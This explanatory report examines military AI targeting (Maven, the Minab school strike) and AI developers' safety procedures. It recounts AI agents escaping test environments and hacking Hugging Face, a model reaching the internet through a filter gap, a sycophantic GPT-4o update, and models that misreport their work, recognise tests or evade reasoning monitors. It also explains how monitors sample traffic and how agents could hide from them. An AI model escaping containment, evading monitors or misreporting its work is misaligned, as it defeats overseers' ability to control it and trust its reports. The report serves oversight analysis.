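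Reviewers tend to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Those tests are too old to show how accurate Maven is now. But a reviewer who doesn't know that snow can make such software less accurate has no reason to check its identifications more carefully on a snowy day. A positive-identification policy could help by requiring the reviewer to cite at least one recent source that the software did not use.

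### No-strike lists and old information

A no-strike list records hospitals, schools and other places that forces must not attack. Software can compare 1,000 proposed targets with the list almost instantly and won't skip a line as a tired person might. But if a school is missing from the list, the software will find no match, and staff may take that as confirmation that the site is safe to attack.

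In the years after an analyst noted changes at the Minab school, staff reviewed the building again but did not correct its entry in the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. Yet even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven could have passed on the wrong entry even if it worked as designed.

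One remedy is for the software to block approval of any target whose latest picture is more than, say, 30 days old until someone has examined a new one. This applies the second-look rule for the bombed house to a database, and a computer can enforce it on every target. It would still fail if the person examining the new picture did not recognise a school.

Another remedy is a no-strike list that updates as new information arrives. A former Civilian Protection Center staff member suggests this in Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, but argues that armed forces first need much better data on civilians. They collect enormous amounts of information about the enemy but comparatively little about aid groups, power networks or where displaced families have gone, and updating the list more often won't make up for poor data.

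Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Zee News reports that a person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg they had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody has published how many errors the functions miss.

### Can a red team keep up?

Confirmation bias misled the people who watched the white Toyota in Kabul. Decision-support software may be the source of the belief that people then try to confirm. An analyst who opens a file labelled "headquarters" may see guards at the gate where someone else would see parents waiting for their children. Reporting on Lavender indicated that operators often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions.

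A red team is meant to challenge that first impression. If its members use the same Maven display as the planners, they can question the planners' reasoning but will not see a note that never reached the system, so they need to be able to search other databases, public maps and local websites.

Red teams also have to choose which targets to examine. In the invented example, analysts approved 950 sound targets and 30 wrong ones from the 1,000 proposed. If a red team has time to examine 40 and picks them at random, its sample will include only one or two of the wrong ones. But if 20 of the 30 are among the 100 targets that have old imagery or stand near homes, picking all 40 from that group would turn up about eight. Software could do this sorting quickly, so AI may help a red team as well as overwhelm it.

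No published test appears to have examined a red team working alongside an AI targeting system, so these expectations rest on reasoning about the method. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) suggested that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, could fill gaps in human cognition that lead to civilian harm. Fatigue and fear of annoying a general would not affect a model, but it will miss the same things the planners miss if all its information comes from their database.

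### The case that AI can protect civilians

The most detailed case for protective AI comes from Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study from the research organisation CNA. They began with the ways in which strikes had gone wrong, then looked for narrow tasks that software might do well. They proposed four to start with:

- **People entering the area.** Drone operators often zoom in on the target in the last moments and miss someone walking towards it. Software could watch the surroundings and raise an alert.
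- **Changes at a site.** Software could compare the pictures behind the estimate of civilian harm with newer ones and point out, for example, extra vehicles beside a building.
- **Swapped targets.** A drone may follow an enemy vehicle and then, after a busy junction, follow a similar one carrying civilians. Software could warn that the vehicle has changed.
- **Protected symbols.** Software could recognise a red cross or red crescent that an operator had missed, perhaps because an infrared camera makes colours hard to tell apart.

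They thought AI was poorly suited to open-ended work, such as finding another way to achieve a mission, though it might pause an attack when it detected certain dangers. Some of the problems also have simpler remedies that don't need AI. In Afghanistan, crews learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire, which helped them spot passers-by.

A review of about 2,000 incidents provides strong evidence that these problems occur, but the evidence that AI would solve them is much weaker. Lewis and Ilachinski matched causes of harm with existing technologies on paper, and the only field experiments they mention are Australian ones on recognising protected symbols. They also suggest two ways AI could have helped in Kabul. An alert might have drawn attention to the family in the courtyard, and a record of ordinary civilian activity might have shown that one of the driver's stops was an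 aid organisation's office. Both suggestions are plausible, but it is easier to pick the right alert when one already knows what went wrong.

A real alert would also produce false alarms. Suppose civilians enter the target area in 20 of 1,000 strikes, and the software detects them in 18 of those but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other 980. Crews would get 116 alerts, about one in six of them genuine, and some crews would probably start to dismiss them.

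Software that warns crews about civilians is safer than software that suggests targets, because a false alarm usually just causes a delay, while a wrongly suggested target can get people killed. The delay matters more when troops are under fire. Crews may also become careless if they assume that no warning means no civilians are present. Lewis and Ilachinski accept that some risk to civilians would remain even with good software.

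### AI tools after the staff cuts

The Pentagon has begun building this kind of software, though it cut most of its civilian-harm staff in the same period. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased annual report by the Civilian Protection Center on two tools. One uses Maven to give commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment. An unnamed defence official said it provided a "better layer of protection" for civilians.

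The other is a prototype assistant that runs on the Army's own AI platform and helps staff analyse data about civilians during operations. In an Army training exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent. Several more Army units have asked for access.

A tool like this could help considerably when few specialists remain and there are thousands of targets. But the 97 per cent figure measures speed, and the published account contains no information on whether the faster assessments were as accurate as the old ones or whether any commander changed a plan because of them. The official's claim is also an opinion without published data to support it. The Pentagon abandoned its shared database of civilian-harm incidents in 2025, so developers of such tools also have fewer records to test them against.

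Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Center, objects mainly that its remaining staff now have little or no influence on operations. He supports them but says that most of their work is "being thrown into the wind". If he is right, better software at the Center will not protect many people unless commanders have to use the results.

The former staff member who wrote for Just Security objects that the Pentagon had put more than $13 billion into AI for fiscal 2026 but had no programme dedicated to protecting civilians with it. This and the Center's report could both be true, because a small office can build a prototype without a programme to fund its development or get it into use. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, notes that the 2022 action plan had already included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk.

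### What officials have established about Iran

By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had published no finding on whether AI contributed to civilian deaths in Iran, but it had confirmed using AI there. Cooper said so publicly, and in June the Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn court declaration that a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to work in Maven. That work helped the military aim more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The declaration, as Just Security reports it, does not specify which targets Grok helped with or how well it performed.

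Officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about the Minab investigation said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, staff were counting on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for. A written procedure naming the person who had to confirm the age of the data could have prevented this.

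Semafor's unnamed sources blamed humans, not AI, for the strike. Semafor added that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab was a fixed site it already knew about. The Decoder reports that the AI model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not establish that it suggested the school. Defense One concluded from the strike that Maven had let targeting move faster than people could check it, which is a reasonable suspicion but the outlet's own inference.

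Just Security mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If they did, another automated alert might have made little difference. A rule against approving the target until someone had resolved the warning would have been more likely to help.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to withhold the Minab report until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The military can answer questions about AI when it chooses to. After a strike on 2 February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that an investigation had found no indication that AI was used in the targeting.

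### Testing the software before the next war

No published evaluation appears to show whether Maven or the Center's tools raise or lower the number of civilians harmed per strike. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says the Pentagon often hides even basic information about its AI systems from Congress and the public. It adds that the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor some of these systems because companies own the technology.

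A good start would be a replay test, which runs the records of a past incident through a new safeguard to see whether it would have caught the problem. Testers could give the software what the military knew about Minab the day before the strike, without telling the operators which target was the school. They would need to mix in hundreds of ordinary targets to measure false alarms, and hold the operators to the time limits of a real campaign.

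The Senate's defence bill would require tests of military AI in realistic conditions, train staff to question and override its outputs, and create a repository of failures. But Just Security found that none of the Senate's proposals systematically required the armed forces to assess the risk to civilians before they started using an AI system. In mid-October, negotiators from the two chambers were still working on the final text.

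## How do AI developers turn incidents into conditions for training and release?

Companies such as Anthropic and xAI supply the AI models that run inside Maven, and each company largely decides for itself what to check before deploying a model. OpenAI rewrote its checks after two incidents. In 2025 it released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and in 2026 a group of its agents broke into another company's systems.

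### A flattering update passes its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

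A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how it happened. To update a model, OpenAI gives it prompts, scores its answers using several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Those buttons help to find bad answers, but people also press thumbs-up because an answer pleases them. Someone who asks whether to resign, for example, may prefer praise for their courage to a question about their savings. The new signal and several other changes had each looked like an improvement on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

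The combined update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their main worry was its tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do.

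OpenAI overruled the testers and launched the update because users in a trial had liked it. It later admitted that this was "the wrong call". The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company had revised that month, also did not cover chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. It deals with severe harm from a model's abilities in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. For these risks, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

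### What OpenAI promised, and what came of it

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Deception, invented facts, unreliability or a bad personality could now stop a release, even if staff could not measure the problem precisely and user trials looked good. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

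These changes give the hand testers' doubts an official place in the decision. But the promise sets no threshold and does not name the person who decides, so the same disagreement could end the same way. A rule with a clear trigger might read:

> If two people testing a model by hand independently report that its manner has got worse, the launch stops. It resumes only when staff have written a test for the behaviour and the model has passed it, or when the head of safety has explained in writing why the testers are mistaken.

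This rule is invented, but the April update would probably have had to wait under it, because more than one tester had complained.

The best evidence of whether OpenAI kept the promise dates from September 2026, when it cancelled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Both are behavioural faults, and in 2025 OpenAI had named deception as a reason to block a launch.

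The decision probably hurt OpenAI's competitive position, since Mowshowitz thought its rival Anthropic already had a clear edge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented it as a normal part of business. But it is a single decision, made while OpenAI was under heavy public criticism for its agents' conduct, so it does not show how much weight hand testers' doubts carry at an ordinary launch.

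In 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and called this streamlining, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The change makes it harder to tell who now does the work that the *Preparedness Framework* describes. It isn't evidence that behaviour reviews got weaker, because the team worked on a different subject from the one at issue with GPT-4o.

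### Agents under test break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to. They were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

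Staff had raised concerns before this incident too. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised that it needed to move faster.

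Better monitoring might not have stopped the agents in July. But in both cases, people with doubts had to persuade those who were trying to get a release out, and work continued in the meantime.

OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about GPT-4o in favour of launching. Its rules of August 2026 partly reverse this approach by favouring a pause when staff are unsure about a serious security alert. If OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule specifies a trigger, a deadline, an action and the people responsible for it.

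The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The pause lasted two weeks for the latest models the company meant to deploy and longer for its largest planned run. It also stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed each job before letting it resume. Help Net Security reports that a significant number of these jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

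By then OpenAI considered its original *Preparedness Framework*, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that could hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI planned a new version that would cover training as well as deployment.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines on what a team should have to show before it continues a frontier training run. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not apply to internal or external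 deployment, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The technical part of a safety case covers how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Much of the evidence on behaviour concerns the training tasks. If a task lets a model get a high score by cheating, the model may learn to cheat, so people and AI agents should search the tasks for such flaws and fix them. The team should also track whether the model can recognise a test, and set a threshold beyond which the training run may not continue. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results provide little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

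In practice, a series of people can object to the team's case. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes this process in detail. Once the team has written its case, a colleague looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent. The team must then reply. Suppose it argues that a new model is safe to train further because it misbehaved in fewer tests than the last one. The colleague might answer that the new model also recognises tests more often, and ask for the results from the tests it didn't recognise.

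The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in that person's performance review. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. OpenAI should have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if someone finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

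After a serious incident, OpenAI's proposed guidelines call for researchers to look for causes in the training itself. They can remove one ingredient of the training and see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model from the same point to find out how often it misbehaves. Employees can ask for the raw records, and OpenAI would publish the findings after the investigation. The company should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model so that staff can undo the effects of its output (Yang Liang, 2026, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). Tracing matters because developers often use one model's output to train or test another.

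### How much three vetoes add

Suppose that each of three leaders would notice a serious flaw in a safety case half the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. If they all read the same document with the same release date in mind, they may well miss the same flaw, and in the worst case the chance falls to 50 per cent. Vetoes also stop sound work, and if each leader wrongly rejected 5 per cent of safe runs, again independently, the company would lose about 14 per cent of them.

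Mowshowitz would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that the power is not limited to one level of management. People at different levels are less likely to miss the same problems. A veto for technical staff would also have given the two employees who emailed the executives a way to stop the tests. Under OpenAI's version, the company could choose an employee in their position to write the dissent, but the leaders would still decide.

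He also thinks a model's attempt to do something forbidden should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is a sensible addition, because otherwise a company might investigate only after the safeguard fails. He worries that the guidelines rely on listing risks, which is a weakness if the real danger is not on the list.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he left this autumn, argues more generally that the company fixes problems only after they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI's record gives him some support. The company added its sycophancy test after releasing a sycophantic model, and its 30-minute rule after a break-in. The dissent is the part of the new guidelines most likely to improve on this, because its author can raise a failure that has never happened.

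### From "should" to "must"

The guidelines were recommendations, but OpenAI was already following them. By 23 October it was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation could go ahead, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Those cases now had to include the results of having its own models search for ways out of the training environment.

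On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that authorises research jobs and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that researchers must link every job that runs agents to an approved safety case. In about six weeks, a recommendation had become a requirement for a large class of research. The software can enforce the requirement but cannot judge the quality of a safety case. Raj does not say who approves the case for an ordinary research job, or whether the three leaders with vetoes ever see it.

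### A safety review before each stage

The September guidelines covered training but not release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a scheme that covers both. A model moves from a research stage, where staff train and test it in closed environments, to internal and external deployment. Before each move, OpenAI requires a safety review, in which reviewers must judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it will be able to access.

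The evidence developers need changes as a model moves from research to internal use. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave, so it depends mainly on restricting and monitoring it. Once employees start using the model, they can connect it to the internet, the company's code and staff Slack messages, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company then relies more on evidence that the model behaves as intended. Internal deployment is where a model first gets broad access to real systems, though it attracts less attention than a public launch.

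OpenAI is less clear about who approves the move from one stage to the next. It writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This does not specify which decisions must go to either body, or whether the individual vetoes proposed for training runs also apply to deployment. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has also engaged four outside assessors to complement its safety cases.

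For now, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored web pages so that they can still learn to browse. It resumed training this way on 1 October, after an 11-day pause prompted by another escape in September. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that the company has not explained what those improvements would be. Without a stated condition, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether OpenAI has lifted the restriction too early. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic has also begun to limit internet access for its newest models.

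### What Anthropic stopped and restarted

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had to write new conditions after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter US Rep. Casar's office sent to the company. Anthropic began searching its test records only after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in.

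Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what the company had paused and what it had restarted. The training environments in the table are the simulated settings and tasks used to train a model through reinforcement learning.

| What Anthropic paused | Position on 31 August | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed | New real-time monitoring and stronger isolation |
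| Outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed | A set of practices for partners |
| Higher-risk training environments | Most training resumed | New monitoring |
| Some of the high-risk environments | Still paused | Manual review or updated monitoring |

Some of the practices for partners address a specific cause. In the incidents at the outside evaluator, the prompts said Claude had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. Partners should therefore check the connection before every evaluation and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements of fact. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task often looks for a way around its limits. These rules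 are specific enough for an evaluator to follow without guessing what Anthropic meant.

Anthropic restarted the tests before it had finished investigating and while an independent review was still only planned, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. This is much like the short procedure that NATO allows during an operation, in which staff act on the most likely cause and return to the problem later. Restarting was reasonable if the new safeguards addressed the main danger, but Anthropic could not yet be sure that they did.

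Anthropic had already tried something stricter in April, when it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than they could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. Each repaired environment then needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

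Also in April, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive and at one point moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. But the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the unauthorised access happened.

In a later assessment, Anthropic found that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, so it also added tests aimed at the behaviour. One test gives the model a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that it cannot solve within the permitted limits, to see whether it goes beyond them.

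Anthropic's conditions are more specific than OpenAI's about what has to change before a given activity restarts. However, the August post does not name an official who approves a restart, and it mentions no individual veto like those in OpenAI's guidelines.

### Rules, guidelines and aspirations

The companies describe all these measures in similar language, but some measures bind staff much more tightly than others. In the table, a rule is something the company requires, a guideline is something it recommends, and an aspiration is a goal it has not reached.

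| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: behaviour problems can block a release | Rule promised in 2025, with no threshold |
| OpenAI: pause if staff cannot explain a serious alert within 30 minutes | Rule |
| OpenAI: an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents | Rule, enforced by software |
| OpenAI: a safety review before each new stage | Rule, with the approver unclear |
| OpenAI: no live internet access in frontier training | Rule for now, with no stated condition for ending it |
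| OpenAI: dissents, individual vetoes and published investigations | Guidelines that the company is putting into practice |
| OpenAI: safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation | Aspiration |
| Anthropic: new certificates for repaired training environments | Rule |
| Anthropic: practices for outside evaluators | Guidelines that Anthropic has asked partners to commit to |
| Anthropic: a verifiable way for the industry to pace development together | Aspiration |

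The rules are mostly the companies' own, and the companies can change them. The law adds some outside pressure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, links the company's procedures to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. But the processes it describes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and only in some cases to those deployed internally. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, when the main protection is still the company's own requirements.

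## Do the AI developers' new procedures work?

Most of these rules were only a few months old by early December 2026, so there is little evidence about them yet. Most of that evidence concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from OpenAI itself. Some of the rest comes from the state of California, which is suing the company. Very little comes from outsiders who have examined the systems.

### A second escape

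On 20 September 2026, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet again. Its task was to identify a person mentioned on a blog. OpenAI had meant to isolate the model, but the model sent an unauthorised question to an outside chatbot through a gap in a network filter.

Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives the timeline from the company's report. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown should have ended it much sooner, and staff were confused when it failed.

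OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts would seem to apply when a model reaches the internet from an isolated environment. If it did apply, the staff's delay was about five times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped this access, and had teams of its own agents try to break out of the training environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October. It says it found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

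Researchers had given the attacking agents code and hints, so the exercise was in some ways a harder test than a real escape attempt would be. But the training systems still have the outside connections they need to operate, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps.

### Did the rules fail, or did they limit the damage?

OpenAI stopped its riskiest work in August and reviewed it job by job, but a configuration mistake still let a model out the following month. The September incident was smaller than the July attack, which involved hundreds of agents and lasted more than two days. In September, one model questioned one chatbot, and a person was looking into it within 20 minutes.

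OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, grouped the company's planned improvements under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. In September, containment failed, and so did alignment, since the model went beyond its authorised task. Monitoring worked, and the response began well but took far too long to stop the run. The critic is therefore right that prevention failed, and the defender is right that OpenAI noticed much faster.

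It is less clear that the rules explain why so little harm followed. The July agents were taking a hacking test, which gave them more reason to look for computers to attack than a model trying to identify someone on a blog would have. If a model in a hacking test had escaped on 20 September and kept running for two and a half hours after the alert, the outcome could have been much worse.

The incident is still the best evidence that OpenAI's monitoring has improved, because nobody staged it. But it is a single case, and OpenAI knows about it because the monitoring worked. Escapes the monitors missed would not appear in the company's account unless someone found them later.

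### Replaying the July break-in

On 29 October OpenAI published the result of a test in which its engineers replayed the recorded activity of the July agents through the new monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents.

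That seems right, even allowing for the slow response in September. If staff had again needed two and a half hours after the alert, they would have stopped the agents about three hours after the escape, with more than 27 hours to spare. But that margin is based on how long the July agents took to reach Hugging Face, and more capable agents might need much less time.

The test is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes that no independent validation of it has appeared. The same article reports that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the July evaluations in which the attack began. The test therefore shows that OpenAI has closed a serious gap in its monitoring, though part of the improvement comes from having the monitors on at all.

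Even with independent validation, a successful replay would be weak evidence that a monitoring system would catch new kinds of incident. Suppose an outsider thinks a system is equally likely to be broad, catching 90 per cent of new kinds of incident, or narrow, catching 30 per cent. Engineers who had studied the July break-in would make sure that either kind of system caught it, so a successful replay would barely change the outsider's view. If the system caught one incident the engineers had never seen, the probability that it was broad would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. If it caught three independent ones in a row, the probability would rise to 96 per cent.

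The recording also captures only how the July agents acted without such a monitor, and agents that know about a monitor may try to hide from it. The alert time alone does not show how often the system raises false alarms. If it sent staff hundreds a day, the alert about Hugging Face might have waited in a queue.

OpenAI's monitoring makes some allowance for unfamiliar behaviour. Its first layer checks a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether this layer can detect unknown forms of misconduct, so the system also sends a random 5 per cent of unflagged traffic to a second layer, where another AI model reviews it. If the first layer missed a new kind of misconduct completely, each suspicious exchange would have a one in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer. With 45 such exchanges, the chance that at least one reached it would be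 about 90 per cent. Random sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a long campaign like the one in July than a single brief act, though in both cases the reviewer still has to recognise the misconduct.

### A harder test

A stronger test would use incidents that the people who tuned the monitors had not seen. Outsiders could write them, hide them among thousands of ordinary transcripts, and record misses and false alarms. Some of the test agents should try to evade the monitors. The test would also need many incidents, because monitors that caught 60 out of 60 could still miss about 5 per cent, by the same arithmetic that applies to a run of strikes without a civilian death.

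The test should also include the staff. In September the alert came quickly but the shutdown failed, so a test that ends with the alert would not cover the shutdown. OpenAI could stage an escape without warning the people on duty and measure how long they take to stop the run.

OpenAI has done some of this. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the company also tested its monitors on simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable them. These tests are better evidence than the replay if the engineers had not already adjusted the monitors to those simulations.

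The only independent finding on this point is unfavourable. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, announced on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the repairs.

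### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is valuable evidence because a finding about a model's behaviour changed what the company did. Completed reviews alone would not show this, since a company can complete every review it has promised and still release every model. OpenAI now cites Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

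It is harder to tell whether a release condition led to that decision, because OpenAI's 2025 promise set no threshold and the company did not publicly describe its stage-by-stage safety reviews until November. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a written test, or executives may have judged it too risky without one. Either could lead to a sensible decision, but only a written test would let outsiders predict what OpenAI will do with the next model.

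OpenAI has since released that next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes from its system card, the developer's report of its test results. On most alignment tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the earlier public version, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had shelved partly because it wasn't honest about its own work.

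The two decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.2 Astra could be much more honest than the shelved model and only slightly less honest than GPT-6 Astra. To check this, an outsider would need all three models' results on the same tests, and a threshold that OpenAI had set before seeing those results.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested and is better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These admissions are credible because they don't flatter the company, but they also weaken the case for the release by making good test scores less reassuring. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI responded by adding monitoring and further alignment checks before the release, but the monitoring will help less if models keep getting better at evading it.

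### What the outside assessors will examine

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements under which four organisations will place their researchers inside the company. The table combines the account in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

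| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and approved employees |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms agreed with OpenAI, narrower than METR had proposed |
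| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests miss bad behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Described only as "deep access"; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four appears to have published a report by 5 December. Transluce was not due to start until that month, and Apollo plans two reports, which have no announced date.

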